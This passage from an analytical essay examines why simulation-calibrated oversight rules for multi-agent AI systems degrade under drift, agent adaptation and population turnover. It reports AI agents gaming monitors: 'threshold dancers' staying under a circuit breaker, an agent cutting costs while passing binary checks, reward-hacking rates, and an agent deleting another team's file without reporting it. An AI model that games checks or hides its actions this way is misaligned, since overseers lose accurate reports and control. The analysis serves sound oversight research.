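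This is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose it is at most $d$ under every setting. Moving probability from one outcome to another changes the payoff by at most $B$, so the simulation's error, $e(g) = J_{\text{live}}(g) - J_{\text{sim}}(g)$, is at most $Bd$ in either direction.

Now let $g_0$ be the setting that was best in the simulation and $g_1$ the one that is best in the live system. Keeping $g_0$ costs

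$$J_{\text{live}}(g_1) - J_{\text{live}}(g_0) = \left[J_{\text{sim}}(g_1) - J_{\text{sim}}(g_0)\right] + e(g_1) - e(g_0) \le 2Bd$$

The rule $g_0$ was best in the simulation, so the bracket cannot be positive. Each error adds at most $Bd$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same step for an agent that learns in an approximate model and then acts in the real world.

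The loss can equal the bound. Suppose two settings each succeed half the time in the simulation, and the designer picks one at random. If the chosen setting succeeds 40% of the time in the live system and the other succeeds 60% of the time, then $d$ is 0.1 and the loss is 20 percentage points, which equals $2Bd$.

In practice, a designer has a limited number of runs and may miss the simulation's true optimum, which adds further error. Hut and Masoero, in their own setting, separate this sampling error from the error caused by a model that misrepresents customers, and note that the two need different remedies. Simulating more customers reduces only the sampling error.

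An operator also cannot measure $d$ in full, because it covers every setting and the live system uses only one at a time. In addition, a search for the best threshold is more likely to select a setting whose performance the simulation overestimates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns of the same bias in planning, where a planner working with an imperfect model may favour plans that succeed only because of the model's mistakes.

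### How small differences accumulate

A simulation can be nearly right at every step and badly wrong about a whole run. Suppose that, in any given state, the simulated and live systems differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation over what happens next. One can then pair a simulated run with a live one so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they agree on the next step with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. After $T$ steps,

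$$d \le 1 - (1-\delta)^T$$

Lobel and Parr derive this rate for the distribution of states. Older proofs of the simulation lemma, the standard result on errors of this kind, in effect added up the per-step errors and could count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the lemma both for whole trajectories and step by step.

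SWARM's runs had 300 steps, for which the formula gives these limits:

| Largest difference per step, $\delta$ | Largest difference over the run, $d$ | Largest cost of keeping the old setting, $2d$ as a share of $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 52% |
| 1% | 95% | no useful limit |

The limit becomes useless once $d$ passes one half, because the cost can never exceed $B$ anyway. Over 300 steps, a difference of about 0.23% per step is enough to push $d$ past one half.

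If the payoff builds up evenly over the run, these figures are too pessimistic, because an error in the last step does not affect the payoff from the first 299. By Lobel and Parr's formula for runs of fixed length, a difference of 0.1% per step can shift the total by at most 13.6% of its range, and keeping the old setting can lose at most twice that. Their worst case is a system with a trap, in which one model always stays in a state that yields a payoff and the other has a small chance at each step of leaving it forever. Exiling an agent permanently or emptying a fishery would be similar. By contrast, if each step does not depend on earlier ones, the average payoff is off by at most $\delta$ times the range for one step, however long the run.

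Errors also add up across agents. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied simple statistical models that stand in for language-model agents, and gives the limit

$$|\mathbb{E}_P O - \mathbb{E}_Q O| \le \text{range}(O)\,\sqrt{D/2}$$

where $O$ is any bounded outcome for the group, $P$ is the real process and $Q$ the stand-in. $D$ is a sum over all steps of how badly $Q$ predicts each agent, as measured by relative entropy, plus a term for any correlation between agents' choices that $Q$ leaves out. Say seven agents each make 300 independent yes-or-no choices with a true probability of 50%, and the stand-in uses 50.7%. Each choice adds only about 0.0001 to $D$, but after 2,100 choices the limit has grown to 32% of the outcome's range.

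A looser limit does not necessarily mean a larger error than a tighter one. In Itkin's reanalysis of 9,455 published runs, information about an agent's neighbours improved predictions of individual opinions in all 16 settings, but how much it improved predictions of the group's average depended on the test. Itkin therefore recommends checking group outcomes directly.

### When an inaccurate simulation is good enough

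A defender of calibrated rules can reply that a designer only needs to rank the settings correctly, and the cost equation supports this. If the simulation overstates every setting's payoff by the same amount, $e(g_1) - e(g_0)$ is zero and the old setting is still the best. The ranking of two settings changes only if their errors differ by more than the gap between their payoffs.

Epidemiology provides the best evidence for this reply. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked 16 groups to project the effects of four plans for reopening workplaces during the Covid-19 pandemic. The 17 resulting models disagreed widely about the number of infections but mostly ranked the plans in the same order. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* describes similar agreement in earlier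 work on Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease. Similarly, in robotics, the simulator in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) correctly predicted which of two robot controllers was better in eight of nine comparisons, although its estimates of their success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average.

Still, the reopening plans were easy to rank. They ran from keeping workplaces closed to opening them all at once, and almost any model of contagion will predict more infections with more contact. A suspension threshold usually has its optimum in the middle, because being too strict and being too lax both do damage, so the ranking depends on the size of each effect. Agreement among the models also doesn't show that their ranking was correct. Shea and colleagues compared their projections with 84 real counties and found a median of 48 deaths against a projected 73, but all of those counties had kept workplaces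 closed, so the comparison could not test the ranking.

Studies that examine rankings and directions more closely are less reassuring. Hut and Masoero's simulated customers got the direction of the effect right in 70% of experiments, but always guessing "positive" would have been right 57% of the time, and repeating a real experiment would give the same direction only 69% of the time. They conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence of any predictive signal. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) likewise cautions that rankings from language models are coarser than they look.

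Policy rankings can reverse even when the agents do not change. *Metric Aggregation Divergence* (2026) studied cases where the program that searches for the best policy and the program that evaluates it summarise the same runs differently, for instance when one uses the final step and the other uses the average. With one mismatched pair of summaries, rankings reversed in 91% of cases in a model of residential segregation and 68% in a model of wealth exchange, but only 10% in a predator–prey model whose populations moved mostly in one direction.

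A population shift that moves the best setting may do little harm, because many optima are flat. Near the top of a smooth curve, the loss grows with the square of the error, so a slightly wrong setting loses little. In SWARM's audit sweep, toxicity barely changed and the highest audit rate lowered welfare by less than 5%, so it would hardly matter if the best rate moved. But if real agents, unlike the scripted ones, behaved worse when nobody checked their work, the curve would be steep near an audit rate of zero, and the designer could not tell this from the sweep.

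### A threshold under two kinds of drift

Suppose an operator gives every agent a toxicity score and suspends those above a threshold. Honest agents' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Harmful agents have a mean of 0.45 and the same standard deviation, and make up 10% of the population. Suspending an honest agent and missing a harmful one are equally costly. If $q$ is the harmful share, $\mu_H$ and $\mu_M$ the honest and harmful means, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, the best threshold is

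$$t^* = \frac{\mu_H + \mu_M}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_M - \mu_H}\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The first term is the midpoint, 0.35. The second raises the threshold when most agents are honest, because there are then more honest agents to suspend by mistake. At the resulting threshold of about 0.377, the operator wrongly suspends 0.5% of honest agents and misses 7.3% of harmful ones, for an overall error rate of 1.2%.

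The system can now drift in two ways. Harmful agents might grow from 10% to half of the population with the same scores as before, or they might stay at 10% but lower their mean score to 0.34 while doing just as much harm.

| | Error at the old threshold | New best threshold | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.2% | 0.377 | 1.2% |
| Harmful agents rise to 50% | 3.9% | 0.350 | 2.3% |
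| Harmful agents' mean score falls to 0.34 | 8.2% | 0.356 | 7.8% |

When the number of harmful agents rises fivefold, the score remains as informative as it was. The operator still misses 7.3% of them, so the number missed also rises fivefold. Moving the threshold back to the midpoint lowers the error rate by 1.7 percentage points to 2.3%, which is low for a population in which half the agents are harmful.

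When harmful agents lower their scores, the old threshold catches 23% of them, down from 93%. Recalibration raises this to 37%, but the operator then wrongly suspends more than three times as many honest agents. Suspending nobody would give an error of 10%, so the recalibrated rule is only a little better than no rule.

The score has become less informative because the mean scores of honest and harmful agents, once four standard deviations apart, are now 1.8 apart. Many harmful agents therefore have the same scores as honest ones, and no threshold can separate agents with the same score. To tell them apart, the operator would need another signal, such as a closer inspection of the agents' work.

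Ranking these two kinds of drift by the excess error that $2Bd$ bounds would reverse their order. Keeping the old threshold instead of switching to the new best one adds 1.7 points of error when harmful agents multiply, but only 0.4 when they lower their scores. In the latter case, error rises by 7.0 points under the old threshold and by 6.0 under the new best one, so most of the damage cancels in the subtraction. Both defenses of calibrated rules are therefore correct here, because the old threshold is still nearly the best available and the optimum is fairly flat, but the rule still misses most of the agents it was meant to catch.

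All of these figures would be the same if harmful agents had scored 0.34 from the first day and the simulation had been wrong about them. An operator can't distinguish that case from drift using the current error rate alone, but could if they had recorded a 1.2% error rate at launch.

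## When agents adapt to the rule

In the suspension threshold example, harmful agents lowered their scores but kept doing as much damage as before. The threshold itself may have given them a reason to do this, since the operator was suspending agents with high scores. Economists encountered this problem long before anyone simulated AI agents, because governments set taxes and interest rates using models of how people behaved under earlier policies.

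### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, economists were comparing policies by simulation, much as a designer now compares suspension thresholds. They fitted a model to past data, changed the policy in the model and computed the result. The models had the general form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ the policy and $\varepsilon_t$ a random shock. The parameters $\theta$ describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra pound households spend, and the simulations kept them fixed. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that simulations of this kind could not provide useful information about the effects of a new policy.

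His first premise was that $\theta$ summarises the decisions of people and firms, who do what is best for them in their situation. He added that the best decision depends on what they expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy also changes $\theta$ once people understand it. If $\lambda$ stands for the settings of the policy rule, the parameters are a function of it, $\theta(\lambda)$. A simulation that changes $\lambda$ but holds $\theta$ fixed describes people who have not noticed the new policy. Policy invariance is the assumption that $\theta$ does not depend on $\lambda$.

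One of Lucas's examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A supplier who sees the price of its product rise cannot tell at once whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising, so it produces somewhat more in either case. Output then exceeds its normal level in proportion to unexpected inflation:

$$\text{output gap} = k\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

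Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%. In years when inflation unexpectedly reaches 4%, output is 1% above normal, and decades of data will show this pattern reliably. A simulation based on the pattern would predict that permanent inflation of 4% raises output permanently by 1%. But suppliers would come to expect 4%, the term in brackets would fall to zero, and output would return to normal.

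Lucas also calculated how large such errors could be, using a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Existing estimates treated any change in the credit as permanent. If firms think the credit will soon disappear, however, they have a reason to bring purchases forward. In his model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

$$1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta)$$

where $r$ is the cost of capital (14%) and $\delta$ the rate at which equipment wears out (15%). The chance that a credit now off will be on next year is $q$, and the chance that a credit now on will stay on is $p$. For a credit that firms never expect but then regard as permanent, $q$ is 0, $p$ is 1 and the expression equals 0.29. For one that is typically off for five years and then on for a single year, $q$ is 0.2, $p$ is 0 and the expression equals 1.31. The same credit therefore has 4.5 times the effect on the same firms,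 purely because of how long they expect it to last. (The exact ratio depends on how fast firms adjust, and Lucas assumed one year for convenience.) An operator who halved a transaction tax for a week might see a similar rush of trades, which no simulation of a permanent cut would include.

A model can still forecast well while the policy stays the same, and Lucas praised the short-term forecasts of his day. But a model that accurately predicts tomorrow's toxicity under today's threshold may be useless for comparing thresholds. Lucas also thought that how a government changes its policy matters. He saw no way to predict how people respond to a series of unexplained decisions, which they learn about only gradually, but some hope of using experience with earlier rules to predict their response to a rule that everyone understands. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens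 will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

For AI agents, the argument does not need to assume optimal decisions. Policy invariance fails whenever behaviour depends on the rule for any reason. The agent might read the rule, learn from its penalties by trial and error, or get new instructions from a developer who wants to avoid further suspensions. But some agents ignore the rule, so whether the critique applies to a given population is an empirical question.

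### Goodhart's law

People often confuse the Lucas critique, which is about the link between a rule and behaviour, with Goodhart's law, which is about the link between a measure and what it stands for. Aiersilan and Savitt describe Goodhart's law as the observation that optimising a proxy measure degrades the objective behind it.

Either can apply without the other. Suppose an operator doubles the audit rate and agents respond by making fewer harmful trades. Data from before the change no longer describe them, as Lucas warned, but the toxicity score remains as accurate as before. Now suppose the operator leaves every setting alone for a year, and agents gradually learn which signals improve their scores. The score then becomes a less accurate measure of the harm they do.

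Agents can raise their SWARM proxy score without doing useful work. An interaction that makes no progress on the task still scores 0.6 if it needs no rework, triggers no rejections or misuse flags, and raises the counterparty's engagement as far as the scale allows. Its soft label is then about 0.77, slightly above the honest agents' average of 0.742.

A proxy can also be wrong when no agent is optimising it. In a companion experiment with Claude models, Aiersilan and Savitt found that agents with explicit safety instructions received slightly higher toxicity scores than the others. Their cautious language produced weaker cooperation signals, so the scoring software gave them worse scores. This is a measurement error. Goodhart's law would apply only if agents learned to drop the cautious language to improve their scores.

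The harmful agents who lowered their scores in the threshold example illustrate both problems. They changed their behaviour because of the rule, and as a result the score no longer tracked harm. New data would show the operator how they had responded, but would not make the score track harm again.

### Endogenous non-stationarity

Lucas compared behaviour under one policy with behaviour under another. A definition from machine learning is about the change that begins when someone introduces a policy. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, say that a learning problem has endogenous non-stationarity when deploying a policy changes the transition probabilities, or the reward signal, because other agents adapt to it. They have AI systems in mind, so "policy" here means the way the deployed system chooses its actions. The definition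 works equally well for a governance rule $g$. In the notation used above for stationary dynamics,

$$P_{g,t}(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} T(s' \mid s,a,g)\prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_{i,t}(a_i \mid s,g)$$

The agents' policies have a time index here because the agents are still reacting to $g$. Calling the shift endogenous is a causal claim, since it implies that the policies would not have changed in this way without the rule. If agents finish adapting, the time index disappears and the dynamics are stationary again, though they will differ from those in the simulation. In that case the operator can calibrate the rule on new data. If agents never settle, the new data will go out of date as well. (A related field, performative prediction, studies predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict.)

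Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined Friday evening in 2027. Competing AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Pricing software reacts to the apparent demand, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. Each system performs well on its own objective, and a test against last year's booking data would not have revealed a problem. Trivedi and colleagues call the difference between performance on historical data and performance after everyone has responded the train-test-deploy gap.

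They also point out that AI systems can change in days, while organisations may take months. An operator who reviews a threshold every quarter may therefore face agents that have adapted several times since the last review.

They also claim, more ambitiously, that optimisation undermines itself, because the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the faster others change that behaviour. This is plausible when the exploitation harms the others, as it does in the restaurants. It is less convincing for patterns that benefit everyone. If a marketplace sends more work to agents that finish their tasks, reliable agents have no reason to become unreliable. Adaptation may also be the purpose of a rule. A deterrent works only if agents change what they do, so a designer who assumes they won't can underestimate a rule's effectiveness as easily as overestimate it.

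### The missing break in British data

If Lucas was right, statistical relationships should break when policy changes, and economists can look for the breaks. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, explains the logic with a small model of prices $p$ and the money supply $m$, both in logarithms. The price level depends on money today and on the price that people expect tomorrow, with weights $\beta$ and $\alpha$. The government's rule is that a fraction $\mu$ of today's money supply carries over to the next period, plus a random shock. If people understand the rule, and $\alpha\mu$ is below one, then apart from shocks

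$$p_t = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha\mu}\,m_t$$

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, raising $\mu$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the coefficient on money from 0.67 to 0.91. A statistician who finds a break in the money rule should therefore also find one in the price equation.

Carlo Favero and David Hendry applied this reasoning to the demand for money in Britain in 1992. In their equation, money demand depended on expected inflation, so it should have shifted when policy did. They found a break in the process behind the money supply, but a single money-demand equation with constant parameters fitted the whole period. Hurn and Muscatelli (1992) obtained a similar result for a broader measure of British money. Demand for it apparently had not changed, even though the processes behind interest rates, inflation and wealth all had. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, then collected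 the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and reported virtually no evidence for the critique.

*Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) offers a reason why the breaks might really be absent. Economies undergo large shifts that nobody foresees, and after such a shift a simple forecasting rule that recovers quickly can beat a detailed causal model. Sensible people may therefore use simple rules, such as expecting next year's inflation to equal this year's. A policy change alters the forecasts such a rule produces, but usually not the rule itself. Farmer gives a different explanation, in which people do have rational expectations but more than one outcome is consistent with them. Such models no longer predict a break in the second equation.

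The tests may also have missed breaks that did occur. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) used a model economy in which the critique holds and matters, and found that the standard test could not detect this in samples of realistic size. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) showed that a change of policy can alter the size of the random errors in an equation as well as its coefficients, whereas the usual tests assume that the errors are equally large before and after. When they corrected for this, they found the predicted instability both in simulated data and in American data around the Federal Reserve's change of course in the early 1980s.

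A simulation in Hendry's paper shows how easily a test can miss a break, although he uses it to make a different point. He simulated two variables that each depended on the previous values of both, and reversed the signs of three of the four coefficients halfway through 120 observations. The averages of the two variables stayed at zero. Over 1,000 simulations, a standard test detected the change less than 25% of the time.

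The British result is therefore weaker evidence against the Lucas critique than it first appeared. It is still a reason not to assume that every rule change produces a large response, because the critique does not specify the size of the response.

### Changes too small to notice

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, accept the critique and ask when it is safe to ignore. In their model, the central bank follows one of two regimes, with money growing by about 3% a year in one and 13% in the other. People cannot see which regime is in force, so they start 98% confident in the low-growth regime and update their beliefs as they observe money growth. An intervention has a direct effect, which a model with fixed behaviour would predict, and a further effect if it changes people's beliefs about the regime.

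The table gives both effects on output after four years, in units of the direct effect's normal variation.

| Extra money growth | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 standard deviations a month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 8 standard deviations a month for 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 0.33 standard deviations a month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |

The interventions in the first two rows add up to the same total. The short, large intervention convinced people almost at once that the regime had changed, but they changed their minds again when it stopped. The small, persistent one lowered their confidence that the old regime still held to 4%, and this change in beliefs cancelled the whole gain in output that a fixed-behaviour model would have predicted. Halving the persistent intervention greatly reduced the effect of changed beliefs.

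Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effect is well within two standard deviations of normal variation. When they replaced the two regimes with milder ones based on American history, even the larger of the two persistent interventions barely affected beliefs. They conclude that many changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that a model with fixed behaviour can forecast their effects reliably.

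Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, describe forecasts based on unannounced policy changes as sensible for modest interventions over short periods, and treat announced changes as a separate case. But the best path they computed for American interest rates from 2006 required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which they admit makes it less credible that the public would be surprised every time.

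### Agents that can read the rule

Leeper and Zha's argument depends on people having to infer the policy from what they observe. Suppose an operator quietly raises the audit rate from 10% to 15%, and an agent starts out 98% confident that the rate is still 10%. If the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, it will need about 320 interactions before it considers the two rates equally likely. If the operator raises the rate to 50% instead, it will need about eight. So a small change goes unnoticed for longer if the agent has only its own experience to go on. But a developer who pools the records of a hundred copies of the agent would need only three or four interactions from each to reach the same point for the rise to 15%, and an agent that can read the current settings needs none, however small the change.

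However, agents can notice a change without responding to it. Harrison (2014) uses Leeper and Zha's test to assess whether publicly announced plans for interest rates would make people revise their beliefs about how the central bank conducts policy. By analogy, an agent that reads that a threshold has moved from 0.37 to 0.35 might regard this as routine maintenance and carry on as before.

Whether an agent adapts to a rule depends on its incentives. Suppose a risky trade gains an agent 1 and an audit would bring a penalty of 8. The trade is worthwhile at an audit rate of 10%, where the expected penalty is 0.8, but not at 15%, where it is 1.2. In a varied population, agents have different break-even points, so a small change in the audit rate affects only a few of them. But if a thousand agents run on the same language model with the same instructions, they may all stop making the trade at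 once. An operator who relies on small changes having small effects is therefore assuming that the agents differ.

Hendry's argument about simple forecasting rules applies to only some AI agents. An agent that has the new threshold in writing does not need to forecast it. But many agents have a fixed model, a task and no information about the governance rules, and they may behave the same way whatever the rules are. Aiersilan and Savitt report some evidence of this stability. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 54 multi-agent episodes, some with instructions to act adversarially. None of 19 statistical comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for multiple testing. However, the study tested the effect of instructions, not of governance rules. With only 54 episodes, it could easily have missed a real effect, as the tests on British money may have done. Both models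 also date from 2024.

Another of their experiments suggests that agents do respond to their surroundings. In markets with deceptive traders, GPT-4o Mini turned down about 73 of 80 possible trades. Aiersilan and Savitt interpret this as a rational reaction to deception, but their summary gives no refusal rate for honest markets, so the model may tend to refuse trades whether or not traders are deceptive.

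A language model can also react to a rule without acting strategically, through the kind of shift in character that Lin and colleagues found. The Lucas critique would still apply, because the agents' behaviour would depend on the rule, but a designer could not predict their response from their incentives.

The evidence from economics therefore gives little reassurance about agents that can see the settings and can gain by responding to them. It is more relevant to agents that never see the settings and that developers rarely update.

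### Charging agents for harm in SWARM

SWARM's harm-charging experiment shows the effect of a rule when agents do not adapt to it. As the charge rose, toxicity stayed at 0.315 while welfare fell from 262 to −68. The decline was almost perfectly linear, at about 33 units of welfare for every ten percentage points of the charge.

One would expect a straight line if agents made exactly the same trades at every level of the charge. Each harmful outcome in this experiment does outsiders 2 units of harm, so an average interaction does an expected 0.63 units. If each party pays for that harm in full, as SWARM's payoff formulas allow, the charge comes to 1.26 per interaction. Dividing the total fall of 330 by 1.26 gives about 262 interactions, regardless of the charge.

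On this reading, a share of one means that each party pays for all the harm, so together they pay for it twice. At a share of 0.5 they pay for it exactly once, and welfare is still positive, at 97. The agents' activity is also worth 97 in total, counting outsiders, at every level of the charge, because the activity never changes. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that full charging makes the system unsustainable at this level of harm, but the negative total comes from charging for the same harm twice and counting the payments as a loss.

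Agents that could refuse unprofitable trades would behave very differently. With the payoffs in this experiment, and leaving aside taxes and reputation, a trade is worth accepting only if its soft label $p$ satisfies

$$p \ge \frac{1+4\rho}{3+4\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share each party pays. The minimum label is 0.33 without a charge, 0.60 at a share of 0.5 and 0.71 at a share of one. The sloppy interaction described earlier, with a label of 0.58, would be profitable without a charge and unprofitable at a share of 0.5. The charge would then reduce toxicity by discouraging the worst trades.

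The companion experiment with an adaptive acceptance threshold offers some evidence of this. Besides the 34% fall in toxicity, Aiersilan and Savitt report that welfare was 137% higher than with a fixed threshold when agents bore the full charge. It is less clear what adapted. In their results table, they attribute both improvements to the acceptance threshold, which could have lowered toxicity by letting fewer bad trades through. In their discussion, they attribute the recovery in welfare to learning agents that improved their work after being rejected. Only the second explanation involves agents changing their behaviour in response to a rule, so the fall in toxicity is not clear evidence that they did.

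A change in results can be mistaken for adaptation. When Aiersilan and Savitt varied how quickly reputations fade, welfare was 118 with no fading and 108 when agents lost 30% of their reputation every epoch. They suggest that fading discourages cooperative agents who rely on the trust they have built up. But these agents are scripted too, and reputation is part of each agent's payoff, so lower reputations reduce welfare even if no agent acts differently.

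### Threshold dancers and cost-cutters

SWARM includes agents that take account of a limit, called "threshold dancers", which aim to stay just inside the level at which the circuit breaker would freeze them. Aiersilan and Savitt ran three of them with two honest agents and three cautious ones that reciprocate good treatment. Toxicity was 0.353, and every run failed the scenario's success criteria.

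Aiersilan and Savitt say the dancers escaped by operating just below a freeze threshold of about 0.35, but the breaker in this scenario froze agents only above 0.80, close to the highest toxicity SWARM's formula can produce. The dancers may therefore have escaped more because the threshold was lax than because they exploited it. Running the same population under several thresholds would show which explanation is right, because the toxicity of true dancers would rise and fall with the threshold.

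If it did, the earlier threshold sweep would be a poor guide for such a population. Dancers would move to just below any limit the operator chose, filling the gap in scores that apparently made 0.35 work. Tightening the limit would then keep reducing toxicity until it began to catch honest agents, and the best setting would probably be lower than 0.35.

The dancers' scenario also had the highest welfare of the seven, at 355, against 181 in the ungoverned baseline. It had eight agents and the baseline had five, so the difference per agent was smaller, at 44 against 36. These two scenarios used the same payoffs, but not all seven did. For example, a trade with a soft label of 0.7 creates an expected surplus of 1.10 in the baseline and 1.65 in the adversarial scenario, before any costs or reputation effects.

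The clearest illustration of Goodhart's law in the SWARM work is a companion study of an agent that optimises itself to save money. Over 20 epochs and 579 interactions, the agent went through phases that Aiersilan and Savitt label farming, drifting and degraded. It cut its cost per interaction by 98% and its work got worse, but it still passed the binary checks on its acceptance rate and benchmark results. Four continuous measures, including the trend in toxicity and the variability of quality, each showed the decline.

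Aiersilan and Savitt describe this as a simulated agent that degrades through distinct phases. If someone scripted those phases, the study shows that continuous measures can detect such a decline, but not that an agent would discover the strategy on its own. The comparison also favours the continuous measures, because the agent had to satisfy only the pass-or-fail checks. If its earnings had depended on its soft label, it would have had the same reason to optimise the label too.

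## When the population itself changes

Population turnover brings in different agents, whereas strategic adaptation is a change in how the same agents behave. Turnover can make a system stop matching its simulation even if no agent changes its behaviour. If an operator sees more harmful trades this month than last, either may be the cause.

### Forms of turnover

The simplest form is entry and exit, which changes the number of agents. This alone can change behaviour, even if all the agents are identical. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, analyse groups whose members share a fixed cost $\kappa$ and hand their decisions to a leader. The leader can exploit a member for a gain of $d$ per round, but the member may notice and leave, and the leader then pays a larger share of the cost. In a group of $m$ agents, exploiting a member does not pay as long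 as

$$\alpha\,\delta^L\,\frac{\kappa}{m(m-1)} \ge d\,(1-\delta^L)$$

where $L$ is the number of rounds before members may next leave, $\delta$ the chance that the game continues after each round, and $\alpha$ the chance that an exploited member notices and goes. With $\kappa = 30$, $d = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, the condition holds for groups of up to 15. In a group of 16, losing one member costs the leader too little to matter, so a single arrival can make exploitation profitable. If members have to stay for five rounds at a time, the limit drops to six. The derivation assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves. Where replacements are easy to find, the threat of leaving is weaker and the limit is lower.

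Turnover can also change the mix of known types while the number of agents stays the same, for instance when an adversarial agent replaces an honest one. This is the easiest form to handle, because a designer who has scripts for both types can rerun the simulation with the new mix. If the newcomer is of a type nobody has seen before, the designer has no script for it and has to observe it first.

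Finally, a developer can change the language model behind an agent without telling anyone. The agent keeps its name, permissions and reputation, so an operator who only checks the list of registered agents will see no turnover. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security startup's safety tests, shows how much two models from the same developer can differ. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of test runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues put a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, and a larger one, GPT-6 Sol, in identical situations, the two were about equally willing to lead a group, but Sol exploited the group's members more often.

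Turnover does not necessarily violate the stationarity assumption. Suppose 5% of agents, chosen at random, leave every week, and their replacements come from the same pool as the original agents. The expected mix then stays the same, and a simulation that includes arrivals and departures can have stationary dynamics. If the pool changes, the mix shifts. For example, if 10% of current agents are cheaters but 30% of newcomers are, cheaters will pass 20% of the population in the fourteenth week and keep rising towards 30%, even though their share grows by no more than about one percentage point in any week.

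### Why outcomes need not follow shares

One might expect a population with twice as many harmful agents to suffer twice as much harm. That is often wrong, because it takes two agents to interact. If type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of a large population and agents meet at random, a fraction $w_i w_j$ of interactions will have an initiator of type $i$ and a counterparty of type $j$. If $m_{ij}$ is the average outcome of such a meeting, the average for the whole population is

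$$M = \sum_i \sum_j w_i\,w_j\,m_{ij}$$

Suppose harm occurs only when two colluding agents meet, and colluders make up a share $q$ of the population. The harmful fraction of interactions is then $q^2$, so an increase in colluders from 10% to 20% quadruples it from 1% to 4%. If harm instead occurs only when an exploiter meets an honest agent, and $q$ is the share of exploiters, the fraction is $2q(1-q)$. It rises from 18% to 32% over the same range and reaches its maximum of 50% when exploiters are half of the population. Beyond that point, harm declines because fewer honest agents remain to exploit, and an operator could easily mistake the decline for an improvement.

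Outcomes follow shares if each party contributes separately to the result, so that $m_{ij} = a_i + b_j$. The formula then reduces to $\sum_i w_i(a_i + b_i)$, and the designer can test each type alone and add up the results, weighted by share. The designer has to test mixed pairs to check whether the contributions are separate.

Replacing a single agent can have a large effect in a small group. The seven agents in SWARM's threshold sweep form 21 possible pairs, and three of these consist of two honest agents. If an adversarial agent replaces one of the three honest agents, only one honest pair is left, so losing a third of the honest agents removes two thirds of the honest pairs.

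If agents can choose their partners, pairings will depart from these proportions. Mixed pairings become rarer than $2q(1-q)$ if honest agents learn to reject known exploiters. But honest agents have to recognise exploiters to reject them, so this protection is weakest just after new exploiters arrive.

### Adding up cheating rates

Gray Swan's tests of reward hacking (cheating on a task so that it appears complete) are a convenient example because models differ so much. In results from December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

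If each agent in a mixed population cheats at the same rate as it did in the tests, the overall rate is the weighted average $\sum_i w_i r_i$. A population with 90% of its agents on Astra and 10% on Grok would cheat on

$$0.9 \times 0.8\% + 0.1 \times 50.9\% = 5.8\%$$

of its tasks. With a 70/30 mix, the rate would be 15.8%. An operator who had set an audit rate for a population of Astra agents, with eight cheats per thousand tasks, would face 58 in the first mix and 158 in the second. In the first mix, the Grok agents would do 88% of the cheating, so it would be much more efficient to audit by model than at random, provided the operator knew which model each agent ran on.

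These figures hold only if the test rates carry over to the new system, which may not happen even if the agents never interact. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan's headline figure is an average over all 25 scenarios, so a live system whose tasks mostly resemble one of them could have a very different rate.

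Interaction between agents is a more serious obstacle. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, as did 2% of the rest.

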